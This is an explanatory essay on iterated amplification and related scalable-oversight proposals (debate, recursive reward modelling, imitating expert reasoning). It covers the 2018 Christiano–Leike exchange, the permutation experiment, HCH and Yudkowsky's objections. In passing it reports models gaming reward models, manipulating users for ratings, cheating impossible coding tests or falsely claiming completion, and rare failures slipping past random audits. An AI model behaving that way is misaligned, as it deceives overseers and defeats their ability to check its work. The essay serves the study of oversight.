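# Debate, factored cognition, imitating expert reasoning and AlphaGo as instances of amplification

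## The claim and the problem behind it

Iterated amplification is a proposed way to train machine-learning systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge well on their own. Its best-known advocate is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI in 2018. Debate, recursive reward modelling and other proposals from about the same time address the same problem, and the people behind these proposals have disagreed about whether they are separate ideas or versions of one. The disagreement extends to AlphaGo, a program DeepMind built to play the board game Go.

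### Where the training signal runs out

Training a model means adjusting it until its outputs do well by some measure. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) calls this measure the training signal and sorts tasks by where it can come from. For some tasks a program can produce it. A few lines of code can tell who won a game of Go, for example. For others a person has to produce it, for instance by labelling a photograph or judging whether a car drove well. And some tasks are "beyond human scale", meaning that no single person can do them or take in enough information to judge an attempt. The paper's examples include economic policy and designing a city's transit system, which makes a good test case for what follows.

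Suppose a city has two designs for a new public transit system and wants a model that can say which is better. The obvious approach is to ask experienced transport planners to compare many pairs of designs and train the model to give the answers they gave. But the planners' judgements may be a long way from the best available, and the model will learn their mistakes along with their expertise. The alternative is to learn from what actually happened to transit systems over the years. Here Christiano and colleagues point out that new data arrives with a ten-year delay. (It is arguably worse than that, since a city builds only one of the two designs and nobody finds out how the other would have done.)

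In practice, people tend to use a substitute that they can measure soon, such as passenger satisfaction in the first year. This works up to a point, but training optimises heavily for whatever it measures, and a substitute that tracked the real goal under light optimisation can stop tracking it under heavy optimisation. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system trained to maximise the satisfaction that users report, which might maintain fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. A model that designed transit systems for good survey scores might come to favour attractive stations over the maintenance budget.

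### Some terms

Two kinds of training matter here. In supervised learning, the model is trained on inputs paired with the right outputs until it produces those outputs itself. The planners' verdicts on past designs would be data of this kind. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a number called the reward instead of being shown the right output, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The model's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy more exactly as a mapping from the history so far (every action taken and every observation received) to a probability distribution over the next action.

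A video game's score can serve as the reward for training a policy, but nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good transit system. One way round this is to train a second model, called a reward model, which learns from people's feedback what they approve of and then supplies the reward in their place. Leike and colleagues call this approach reward modelling. Its attraction is that it separates learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the policy does.

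Judging a behaviour also takes less skill than demonstrating it. Somebody who cannot do a backflip can still recognise a good one. *New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018) quotes a summary of the DeepMind team's work in which agents learned to do a backflip from people's preferences. Training on judgements can also let an agent outperform the people training it. By contrast, as Leike and colleagues observe, even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it imitates, and much of experts' thinking leaves little trace in their actions. For example, a planner who sees that a proposed interchange will fail because it resembles one in another city may write only "reject" on the form.

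So reward modelling assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. Leike and colleagues state this assumption and note that it breaks down for yes-or-no questions, where the answer gives the judge almost nothing to evaluate. The transit comparison is very nearly such a question. If a model outputs only "design B", the planner still has to do all the work of comparing the designs. Leike and colleagues suggest asking for an explanation as well, because checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one. That helps, but an explanation of why one transit system beats another may run to hundreds of pages of ridership forecasts and cost estimates, and the planner would then need help checking it.

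Leike and colleagues list several reasons why people may be unable to evaluate an outcome directly. The material may be very technical, as machine code is, or highly complex, or it may have too many dimensions to inspect. The effects may arrive late, or the whole domain may be unfamiliar. The transit system has at least two of these problems, complexity and delay. Leike and colleagues conclude that reward modelling cannot solve such tasks if the human judges work unaided.

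Capability is how well a system can do things, while alignment is whether it does what its user wanted. Leike and colleagues describe the "agent alignment problem" as the question of how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. A system can be capable without being aligned, or aligned without being capable. A model that tries to compare the transit designs as its user wanted but gets the population forecast wrong falls short on capability. A model that has learned to write reports that planners find convincing, whatever the merits of the designs, may be very capable but is not aligned.

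A small experiment illustrates the second case. Leike and colleagues reproduce a result from earlier work on Atari games, in which researchers took a fully trained reward model, froze it so that it received no further correction, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's performance kept rising as measured by the reward model, while its actual game score plummeted. The researchers could see this because the game has its own score. A transit system has no such score, so only the reward model's measurement would be available.

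*Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, distinguishes three concepts called "alignment" and argues that a measure that promotes one may work against another. The sense that matters for the exchange below is that of Leike and colleagues, behaviour that matches the user's intentions.

### The problem has not gone away

This work dates from 2018, when the models in question played Atari, but it still matters, and the examples have become less hypothetical. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that carry out safety research on their own successors. It uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. On such tasks, they argue, a human reviewer's approval does not show that the work is correct. Worse,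 training on approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they don't.

They cite developers' figures for current models on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These failures are easy to detect, since anyone can establish that an impossible task was not completed. They worry about research where no such check exists.

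Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that the proposed remedies, recursive reward modelling and debate, will work for these tasks, because neither has a good way of combining pieces of evidence that depend on one another. In the transit case, separate analyses of ridership, revenue and crowding might all favour design B. If all three rest on the same population forecast, the planner has closer to one piece of evidence than three, and splitting the question into parts has made this harder to notice. The criticism deserves some weight because Geoffrey Irving, one of the four authors, was also the lead author of the paper that proposed debate.

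"Scalable oversight", the usual name for methods of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors, also has little track record. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production. Laboratories do not document everything they do, so some may be using them. But outsiders still have to assess these methods mostly by argument and small experiments, so it matters a good deal which methods share the same weaknesses.

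### The exchange of November 2018

Leike and colleagues submitted their paper on 19 November 2018. The next day Vika linked to it on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI safety takes place. Wei Dai asked there whether the proposal was a subset of Christiano's agenda. He said Christiano had already written about something very similar, including the recursive use of reward modelling.

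Wei Dai's reason for asking went beyond credit. If the answer was yes, he would be glad that Christiano's approach was getting more resources, but disappointed because it would suggest that DeepMind was unlikely to produce an approach that was more promising, or even just "uncorrelated". When two research programmes rest on different assumptions, one may succeed even if the other fails. People who mistake a single programme under two names for two such programmes will be more optimistic than they should be.

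Leike replied that he was not entirely sure. When he and his co-authors worked out their ideas on recursive reward modelling, they had understood amplification to be something quite different, namely the method that their paper ended up calling imitating expert reasoning. By the time he wrote the comment he took amplification to be a broad framework for training machine-learning systems with a human in the loop, and he listed five instances of it:

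- Debate: two models argue before a judge, who picks the winner.
- Factored cognition: a mechanism breaks sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks, so that one worker might estimate construction costs and another the waiting times, without either seeing the whole transit plan.
- Imitating expert reasoning: a model learns to copy the steps by which an expert reaches an answer, including the way the expert splits up the question.
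- Recursive reward modelling: assistants that have already been through training help a person evaluate the work of the next, more capable model.
- AlphaGo: the program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and so finds better moves than its first impressions would give.

"It's not obvious to me what isn't", he added, and handed the question to Christiano.

Leike's paper had already described two of the five, recursive reward modelling and imitating expert reasoning, as instances of iterated amplification. The other three claims may have been new, since the paper does not describe those methods that way. AlphaGo clearly differs from the other four methods because the difficulty that led to them does not arise in Go. Christiano and colleagues use Go as their example of a task whose training signal takes no effort to produce.

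Christiano agreed that recursive reward modelling was an instance of amplification, and he mentioned AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, as a case of the same form of training. He thought amplification could use factored cognition, but that people might also study it for other reasons. He denied that debate was on its face an instance of amplification. He did not mention imitating expert reasoning, and he did not accept that the human was an essential part of the framework.

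### Two questions that are easy to run together

Leike's list raises the question of whether the five methods have the same structure as Christiano's framework. In that framework, some procedure makes a model stronger by giving it help, a new model learns to match the result, and the cycle repeats. We can mostly answer the question by checking how each method works, though some answers will depend on how strictly we read the definition.

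Whether a method has the shape of amplification is a separate question from whether it works or is safe, and Wei Dai's worry about correlated bets concerned the latter. In his reply, Christiano presented the safety of the result as a hope that rested on further conditions, for instance that alignment survives each step of the cycle. A procedure can have the right shape and still fail to meet these conditions.

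The transit example shows how this could happen. A planner working with several copies of a model divides the comparison into parts (how useful each design is, what it costs, what might go wrong), assigns them to the copies, and combines their answers into a verdict. A new model then learns to give that verdict directly, and the planner starts again with copies of the new model. This process has the whole structure of amplification. But if the planner never thinks to ask how either design would serve people who work at night, nothing in the cycle necessarily corrects this, and each new model may learn the omission a little more fluently than the last. The planner might also care too little about construction noise. Weighing noise against journey times is a value judgement, and Christiano and colleagues offer no outside measure for it. They hope that the model will learn such judgements from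 the way the person combines the answers, but if the person combines them badly, the model will learn to do the same.

AlphaGo Zero could go through the same cycle and be in a much better position, because the rules determine who won each game. A bad habit of play loses games, and those losses count against it in training. So two systems may belong to the same category and still differ in what matters most for trusting them. The category can still be useful, because methods with a common structure might share ways of failing, and people should know about these before relying on several of the methods at once. Finding out whether they do requires examining each method separately.

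## Iterated amplification: the two steps and the definition

Before asking whether AlphaGo is an instance of amplification, we need a definition that something could fail to meet. Christiano gave one in his reply to Leike, where he described iterated amplification as a family of algorithms with two parts. An amplification step makes a model more capable, typically by letting a person or a procedure call on it many times. A distillation step then trains a fast model to reproduce what the slow, amplified system does, or to earn that system's approval. Each step takes the other's output as its input:

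X(n+1) = Distill(Amplify^H(X(n)))

Here X(n) is the model after n rounds, H is a human expert, and Amplify^H(X(n)) is H working with several copies of X(n). The loop can start from a model that is already aligned, or from one that behaves randomly if the amplification step can handle such a model.

Amplification and distillation are each limited without the other. If a planner consults ten copies of a model, they must produce ten answers, and if each copy consults ten more, that adds another hundred. Distillation without amplification is ordinary imitation, which is usually limited by the ability of whoever is being imitated. When the two steps alternate, distillation brings the compute needed back down to roughly that of a single model, and the planner can then consult ten copies of a better model.

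To run the formula, Christiano and colleagues had to make three choices that it leaves open. They chose question answering as the task. For amplification they used delegation, in which H thinks of a useful subquestion and X answers it, and after a fixed number of subquestions H decides on an answer to the original question. For distillation they used supervised learning, training X to predict the answers given by the combined system of H and X. They suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the combined system and train X to maximise it.

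Amplification doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy, the single copy can still learn from the result. The copies can also work one after another, which helps with tasks that nobody knows how to do in parallel.

### Four processes at once

The formula suggests tidy rounds, in which the model finishes training before the next team assembles. In the 2018 implementation there were no such rounds. Four processes ran in parallel:

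1. The program draws a question Q from a distribution D. H answers it with help from X, and the program stores the whole transcript: the question, each subquestion and X's answer to it, and H's final answer.
2. A second model, H', trains on these transcripts to predict what H does, meaning which subquestions H asks and how H turns the subanswers into an answer.
3. The program draws more questions from D. This time H' plays the part of H, and the program stores each question with the answer that H' and X reach together.
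4. X trains on these pairs of questions and answers.

H' saves the expert's time. Training X takes millions of answers, far more than a transport planner could be expected to give. H' only has to learn how to split a question and combine the subanswers, which is less than X has to learn, so it should need far fewer examples. But as X improves, its subanswers change, and H' has to predict how H would respond to answers that earlier versions of X never gave. The first two processes therefore have to keep running throughout training.

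X answers each subquestion directly, without delegating further, so each training example involves only one level of delegation. All the depth comes from earlier training, which has already taught X to answer the subquestions. The trained model doesn't have to split a question into subquestions to answer it. Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally won't, and that it may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

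D has to cover the questions people care about and every subquestion that H might ask. If D contained only comparisons of whole transit systems, X would get no practice at estimating tunnelling costs, and its answer would be useless when H asked for an estimate. This coverage was easy to arrange in the experiments, but for real tasks the designer would have to ensure it.

H also doesn't have to read the whole input. If a question comes with a hundred-page design document that no expert could absorb, H can look at small parts of it as needed while X processes all of it. This is how the scheme is supposed to handle tasks "beyond human scale", but it also means that an expert may approve an answer without having seen most of the material it is based on.

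### Thirteen bus rides

The simplest of the experimental tasks shows how the loop extends what a model can do. It can be pictured as a city with 64 bus stops, where exactly one bus leaves each stop, going to a single next stop, and exactly one bus arrives at each. Such a rule is called a permutation and is often written σ. The stop one ride from stop x is σ(x), and the stop thirteen rides from x is σ^13(x). The model has to work out which stop a given number of rides leads to, for any number from 2 to 63.

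H can look up a single ride and always gets the right answer. For longer journeys H halves the number of rides:

σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Thirteen is twice six plus one, so σ^13(x) = σ(σ^6(σ^6(x))). H asks X where six rides from x lead, and X outputs stop 40. H asks where six rides from stop 40 lead, and X outputs stop 17. H looks up the bus from stop 17, which goes to stop 5, and answers 5. H never asked X about thirteen rides, but the question and its answer go into the training data, and X learns to output 5 directly.

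Suppose, for simplicity, that training came in separate rounds. At the start X is useless and H can only look up single rides. H can still work out journeys of two or three rides by chaining lookups, since σ^3(x) = σ(σ(σ(x))). Once X has learned these, H can handle journeys of up to seven rides, because half of seven, rounded down, is three. In general, if X can do every journey of up to m rides, then H with X can do every journey of up to 2m + 1. The longest solvable journey therefore grows from 1 ride to 3, 7, 15, 31 and finally 63 in five rounds. A journey of thirteen rides becomes solvable in the third round.

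Distillation saves H a lot of work here. Without it, H would have to split 63 rides into two lots of 31, each of those into two lots of 15, and so on, handling 31 questions in all. This would take 63 lookups, as many as riding the bus 63 times. With distillation, H handles one question, asks X twice and makes one lookup.

In real training, X is always a little less accurate than the amplified system it imitates. The amplified system is a little less accurate on long journeys than X is on journeys half as long, because it needs several of X's answers to be right at once. If X were right about six-ride journeys 95% of the time and its errors were independent, two such answers would both be right only about 90% of the time. So errors can build up with depth even when H makes no mistakes. In practice, Christiano and colleagues began with eight stops and made the problem larger whenever X reached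 85% accuracy on its training data. X's accuracy fell each time, but further training brought it back up.

### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five such puzzles. For each one they counted the calls to H, which here means requests for a demonstration of how to split or combine:

| Task | Question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k steps? | 7,000 |
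| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given a chain of definitions that refer to one another? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the connected group that contains x? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another in a network? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of a function add up to, over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

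For comparison, ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on the true answers, took tens of millions of examples. Amplification matched its results on all five tasks "with at worst a modest slowdown", although X never saw a list of true answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question, because producing the data took about as much computation as training on it. Each training pair took between three and ten calls to X and H' to produce, and X trained on each pair about ten times.

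The gap between thousands and tens of millions is in the demand on the expert, which fell by a factor of roughly a thousand. The total training data did not shrink by that factor, since X needed slightly more training steps than the supervised model, but H' and X generated the data themselves. Reducing the demand on the expert is the right saving if the expert is a person.

In this experiment, however, the expert H was a short program that the researchers wrote by hand for each puzzle, not a person. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, explained that an actual human "introduces complications" and that the team had not tried one yet. It also said the method assumes that a person can break a piece of the task into clearly smaller components and can do very small instances of it unaided. For network security, the person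 might split "defend these servers and routers" into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and interactions between the two. They would also need to be able to tell whether one line of a log file looks suspicious. The experiment was designed so that both assumptions held. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it therefore doesn't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. That needs separate evidence, from work on factored cognition.

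The experiment had other advantages that a transit planner would not have. H's lookups always returned the truth, so the answers were ultimately based on correct facts. For permutations, H's answer was also guaranteed to be right if X's two answers were right, whereas a planner could have accurate figures for cost, ridership and risk and still reach the wrong verdict. A program that halves exponents also has no values for X to learn or miss, so the experiment tested capability and barely tested alignment.

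Within those limits, the result was not trivial, because the training could easily have failed. X was learning from a system made largely of copies of X, so it could have ended up confidently repeating its own mistakes. To reduce this risk, the researchers used a running average of X over the last thousand or so training batches for the copies that helped H', which seemed to steady the process. They also let H answer "?" when the subanswers contradicted each other. The loop was stable on all five puzzles, which was the main thing the researchers set out to show.

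In the shortest-path puzzle, H sometimes works more by proposing options and choosing the better one than by splitting the question into smaller ones. To find the first step from one point towards another, H asks X that same question, then gets a second suggestion by asking again or picking a random neighbour. H checks whether both suggestions are real neighbours of the starting point. If they are, H asks X how far each is from the destination and keeps the closer one.

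### HCH, the ideal case

If the loop runs until another round changes nothing, and distillation loses nothing, then X = Amplify^H(X), which means the model answers every question exactly as H would with copies of that same model to consult. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) calls this ideal "HCH". (paulfchristiano is Christiano's forum name, and the text dates from 2016.) It imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates how Hugh would answer if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on without end. Christiano credits the recursive acronym, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose objections to the scheme come up below.

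Nobody can build HCH, but Christiano defines versions that people could build. For any prediction algorithm P, HCH^P is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH^P. The loop arrives at HCH^P if it converges and P does the distilling. Christiano stresses that HCH^P differs from P's prediction of HCH, because the human at each level consults P's imperfect predictions. Its answers will generally be worse as a result, but people could train it. It also can't be more capable than P. He didn't know whether it would be as capable as P, but his intuition was that it probably wouldn't be.

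Commenters under the post asked whether this regress could ever produce an answer. It ends if Hugh answers whatever he can himself and otherwise asks only smaller questions, but not if he always passes the question on unchanged. In the bus example, each halving brings the number of rides closer to one.

When questions don't shrink, the equation X = Amplify^H(X) may have more than one solution. The commenter cousin_it suggested an answer that brainwashes any human who reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy gives that answer, every copy imitates Hugh perfectly, and the equation holds. paulfchristiano agreed that in such cases specifying H does not determine what HCH is. He said that if a bad solution exists, somebody has to rule it out rather than count on the method to find the good one. Training found a good solution to the shortest-path puzzle, where a question can also lead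 back to itself, but no answer to that puzzle could brainwash the hand-written program it used.

The same commenter asked how much HCH could do with ten levels, if each person thinks for one day and asks ten questions of the level below. That is about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this would be roughly enough to start without calculus and arrive at general relativity, at least if people can also pass along references to each other's work. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter also doubted that work split into single days could get that far, since a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

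Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* uses HCH to bound what the scheme could accomplish with a human overseer. This is a sensible use of HCH, but the bound is little help in understanding how the trained model works. Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, calls the relationship between HCH and the trained models "very commonly misunderstood". No model in the process thinks like a tree of people. The closest thing to a tree is the amplification step, in which copies of a model divide up a task, and in the 2018 experiment that step is only one level deep. Zhu also distinguishes a "weak" HCH, in which people only pass questions down and answers up, from a "strong" one, in which they can talk to each other directly and share a memory. By 2018 Christiano generally meant the strong one.

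### Three premises for a safe result

Christiano hoped that the loop would produce models that are aligned as well as more capable. In his reply to Leike, he gave three premises: amplification preserves alignment, distillation preserves it as long as the overseer is smart enough relative to the model in training, and amplification produces overseers that are smart enough. If all three hold and the loop starts from something aligned, alignment carries over from each round to the next, as in a proof by induction.

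Christiano's standard for alignment is fairly modest. The AI has to be trying to do what its user wants, whether or not it succeeds. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, he said he would even be happy with a system that had no intentions at all, provided it wasn't trying to do something bad.

Small risks compound over the rounds of an inductive argument. If each round had a 99% chance of preserving alignment and the chances were independent, the chance of preserving it through a hundred rounds would be about 37%. Christiano's answer was to preserve a different property, which he called corrigibility. As Zhu explains it, a corrigible assistant is extremely cautious about whether it is really helping and checks with its overseer when it is unsure. Christiano's intuition was that a somewhat corrigible assistant will want to become more so. If that's right, each round might repair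 some of the damage done by the last, and 37% would be far too low. But he also thought corrigibility might not be robust, or that models might not be able to learn it safely, and said that in either case he would be much more pessimistic about the whole agenda.

Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had set out his objections earlier in 2018, before Christiano replied to Leike, but they are relevant to each of the three premises. Christiano answered many of them point by point.

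*Amplification preserves alignment.* Yudkowsky objected that a system can be misaligned even if all its parts are well-meaning. He borrowed John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole holds a conversation in Chinese. If the room is ordering food, the man can't make it order what he likes, because he doesn't know that it is ordering food. Likewise, if decent people each operate one small piece of a computation that none of them understands, their decency can't influence the output. Yudkowsky asked how people who have at most a day and begin with only arithmetic could jointly invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He could not see how they would do it without running an intelligence they did not understand.

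Zhu gives a more everyday case, in which an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes more views as a subgoal. Another group pursues views without knowing what they are for and, without anyone being dishonest, ends up counting every view three times.

Christiano had never argued that aligned parts necessarily make an aligned whole, and he conceded that they may not. He thought that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation pressure, and he hoped to start with weak agents free of that pressure and combine them in ways that add capability without introducing it. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can divide up thinking, and he wanted to settle it with experiments. The five puzzles could not settle it, because nobody doubted that people can divide up puzzles of that kind. Zhu, writing with Christiano's approval,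 lists the question as open.

Part of the proposed remedy is to make the combined system more reliable than its parts. If one copy is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three independent copies is right about 90% of the time, and adding more copies raises the accuracy further. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes voting much less effective.

*Distillation preserves alignment, given a smart enough overseer.* Yudkowsky thought exact imitation would preserve alignment, since a perfect copy of a good person is as good as the person, but he worried about imperfect copies. He gave the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes and also manipulates the computer's memory to emit mobile-phone signals. Anyone can check that it solves the cube, but it is much harder to check that it does nothing else. Similarly, an imitation that people can't tell from the original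 may still differ in ways they can't detect. He also argued that exact imitation is harder than outperforming the original. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats a particular Go master than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. So a model able to imitate people well enough might already be powerful enough to be dangerous.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said that his approach did not depend on it. He wanted the overseer to be smarter than the model in training and to have some insight into how that model makes decisions, which is why the premise includes its condition. Zhu describes the loop as two steps forward and one step back. The new model is more capable than the old one but much less capable than a whole team of the old ones, so the team can audit it. Audits take a lot of resources and must be rare, but the team chooses cases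 at random and penalises any deception severely, so honesty should be the model's best policy.

This seems a reasonable answer to ordinary cheating, but it is weaker against rare failures. Christiano later asked Filan to imagine a system that behaves well except that in one decision in every quadrillion it decides to start killing people. Random audits would almost certainly never find that decision, so the overseer has to be able to find such cases deliberately or recognise the tendency from the model's inner workings. In 2018 Christiano counted both among the main open problems. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he was optimistic about verification, interpretability and adversarial training (searching for inputs that make a model misbehave), while MIRI was pessimistic, and neither side had much evidence to offer the other.

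Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether amplification produces overseers that are smart enough. Yudkowsky doubted that extra copies can always make up for limited ability. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90, living for one day each, would ever invent the wheel. Christiano thought people would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions they face, even if each had only a short time.

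Zhu supports this with a chain of comparisons. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, starting from arithmetic, and that each drop of 20 IQ points makes progress 100 times slower. Then someone with an IQ of 120 would need two billion years, but would eventually finish the proof. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that more time always compensates for less ability, which is the point in dispute. Zhu reports that Christiano didn't think this held for chimpanzees. He believed that there was a threshold and that most people above some level of intelligence had passed it. If the threshold is a little above us, the argument fails, and it isn't clear how anyone would find that out in advance.

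The 2018 paper also requires less of amplification than this premise does. For X to improve, the team only has to be slightly better than X. But an overseer who is 10% better at comparing transit designs may be nowhere near good enough to spot a deliberate flaw in one. The loop could easily keep producing more capable models after its overseers can no longer check them, and X's scores might not show this.

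None of these objections proves that the scheme fails, but together they show that its safety depends on solving several further research problems. Christiano accepted most of this. He and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether the remaining problems were difficult but familiar, or amounted to solving alignment all over again.

### A test for membership

Neither Christiano nor Leike offered a checklist for deciding what counts as iterated amplification. The following five conditions are an attempt to put one together from Christiano's reply and the 2018 paper:

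1. The model with help does better than the model alone.
2. Training passes the result on to a model.
3. The loop repeats, with the new model doing the helping.
4. The standard of a good answer comes from a human and not from an external objective.
5. The amplification step splits the work into subtasks.

Christiano's reply requires only improvement through help, training on the result, and repetition. These requirements are the strict definition, which excludes, for example, training a model on the unaided planners' verdicts, because that involves no help.

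In the paper, Christiano and colleagues require a human to take part because nothing else defines a good answer. They name this lack of an external objective as the key difference from expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero. A month later, in his reply to Leike, Christiano treated the human as inessential. The two positions may be compatible, since the reply concerns the whole family of methods and the paper concerns one use of it, but they differ on whether AlphaGo counts as amplification. Strictly, the paper's own experiment also fails the requirement, because a hand-written program stood in for the human.

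Splitting the work is Christiano's main candidate for the amplification step, but he said there were many other ways to amplify. The shortest-path puzzle, in which the same question is repeated, already meets the condition only loosely.

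## Imitating expert reasoning and judging results

An expert can teach a model by demonstrating how to reach an answer, as in imitating expert reasoning, or by judging a finished answer, as in recursive reward modelling. Leike and colleagues count both as instances of iterated amplification. Neither is an obvious example, because imitation sounds like ordinary copying, which the strict definition excludes, and a person who judges a novel hasn't split up the work of writing it.

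### How many pineapples are there in Denmark?

Leike and colleagues use "imitating expert reasoning" to mean training a model to copy how an expert thinks, in as much detail as the expert chooses. The steps can include "internal" ones that the expert would not normally carry out explicitly. The designers can then improve the copied reasoning and speed it up. In a comment on Vika's post, Leike explained that his team first thought this was amplification itself, and chose the separate name after consulting Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, another researcher interested in how to split up reasoning.

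The paper's example is a system that answers questions in ordinary language. It receives a question Q, calls itself on subquestions Q1 to Qk, and composes their answers A1 to Ak into an answer to Q. Suppose Q is "How many pineapples are there in Denmark?" An expert might make a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from a few quantities that are easier to guess. The expert would ask how many people live in Denmark, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. Leike and colleagues supply no figures, but for illustration we can take 6 million people, two pineapples each per year, and two weeks in storage:

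6,000,000 × 2 × 2/52 ≈ 460,000

Twelve million pineapples pass through the country in a year, but each one is there for only two weeks out of 52.

From demonstrations like this one, the model learns which subquestions to ask and how to use the answers. It can pass each subquestion to another copy of itself, which may answer directly or split the question again.

### When imitation is amplification

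Leike and colleagues list three ways to improve a model that has learned to reason like this, and only one of them is a distillation step.

The simplest way to make the system more capable is to run many copies of the imitator in parallel, or to run it faster. This could serve as an amplification step, but no model learns from it, so the gain lasts only while the copies are running.

Searching for inconsistencies and resolving them could also make the reasoning more coherent. If the model estimates that Danes eat 12 million pineapples a year when it starts from the average Dane, but 3 million when it starts from imports, at least one estimate is wrong, and finding out which would improve the answer. But this doesn't train a new model either, unless someone adds a step in which a model learns from the corrected reasoning.

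The remaining suggestion is to use distillation by training a new model to predict the final answer without expanding the subquestions. Given the question about pineapples, it outputs 460,000 straight away. Leike and colleagues compare it to a game-playing program's value network, which estimates the result of a search without carrying it out.

One round of this produces only a faster version of the imitator. To go further, the imitator has to send its subquestions to the fast model. It could then take on a harder question, such as how much fruit would spoil if Danish ports closed for two weeks, and get the number of pineapples with a single call to the fast model. Another model would learn to answer the harder question directly, and so on. This gives the method the same structure as the 2018 experiment, where H' imitated the expert's way of splitting questions and X learned the answers.

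*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls the closed loop "imitative amplification". In this loop, a model M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M), the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to M. M can stand in for H on a fixed fraction of questions, or more often when it is confident.

Hubinger's definition makes it fairly easy to tell imitative amplification from ordinary copying. Imitation is amplification when the model helps to produce what it imitates, and the cycle repeats. For example, a model that copies a transport planner has a fixed target if the planner works unaided, but if the planner can consult the model, the target improves as the model does. Leike's claim is therefore true of the full method, in which a fast model feeds back into the process, but false of merely training a model to reason like an expert.

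Imitative amplification copies only the answers that H and M reach together, whereas imitating expert reasoning copies the reasoning steps. A team that could keep a human in every round could therefore use imitative amplification without training a model of how the human thinks.

### Can experts say how they think?

Copying the steps is attractive because people can read them. Leike and colleagues hope that if the expert's reasoning is aligned with what the user wants, the improved model will be aligned too. They also expect it to be easier to interpret and trust than a model trained with recursive reward modelling. The approach assumes that experts can state their reasoning, that an imperfect copy keeps the good properties of that reasoning, and that the resulting model can compete with models trained in other ways.

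The pineapple example makes the first assumption look safer than it is, because people who make Fermi estimates already work in explicit steps. Reasoning about matters of judgement is less orderly. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), three annotators compared each pair of creative-writing samples and gave their reasons. These could be redundant, vague or contradictory, so the researchers used Gemini-3-Flash to merge similar points, drop general ones and resolve conflicts. The resulting checklist is useful, but it is not a close record of how any annotator decided.

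*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) has a small example of a mismatch between reasons and verdicts. An AI system read four reviewers' written critiques of a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and inferred that they had given ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8. The actual ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. The AI may have misread the critiques, and four reviews are too few to settle much. But it's also quite possible that the reviewer who gave a 3 was too polite to write down why, in which case a model trained on that review would learn the politeness and miss the reason for the low score.

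Models have a similar difficulty. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compared how well a model could detect a poor answer with how well it could explain the flaw. The researchers generated two answers to a question and chose between them, either by the model's own estimate of whether each was flawed or by how severe people found the criticisms it wrote. In the summarising task, choosing by the model's estimate gave better answers, so the model had relevant information that its criticisms left out. The researchers found no clear trend towards larger models closing this gap.

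One response is to have people supervise the reasoning without producing all of it themselves. Work on this around 2023 focused on mathematics, where a person can usually tell whether a step is valid. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* extends the idea to creative writing, using an automated judge to compare a reward model's written critique, item by item, with the human checklist. This should expose a reward model that picks the right story but gives a bad reason. It is less able to expose one that gives the expected reasons but actually picks whichever story is longer, because matching the checklist doesn't show that those reasons produced the verdict.

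Even if the expert states every step, the copy will be imperfect. Christiano, like Yudkowsky, considers exact imitation generally much harder than solving the task. He adds that an approximate imitation has no particular tendency to keep the properties people care about. His example is a robot that learns to pick up a glass by copying an expert's movements. The hand may close slightly to one side of the glass even if every movement is nearly right. A robot rewarded for lifting the glass can succeed with a clumsy movement that no expert would choose.

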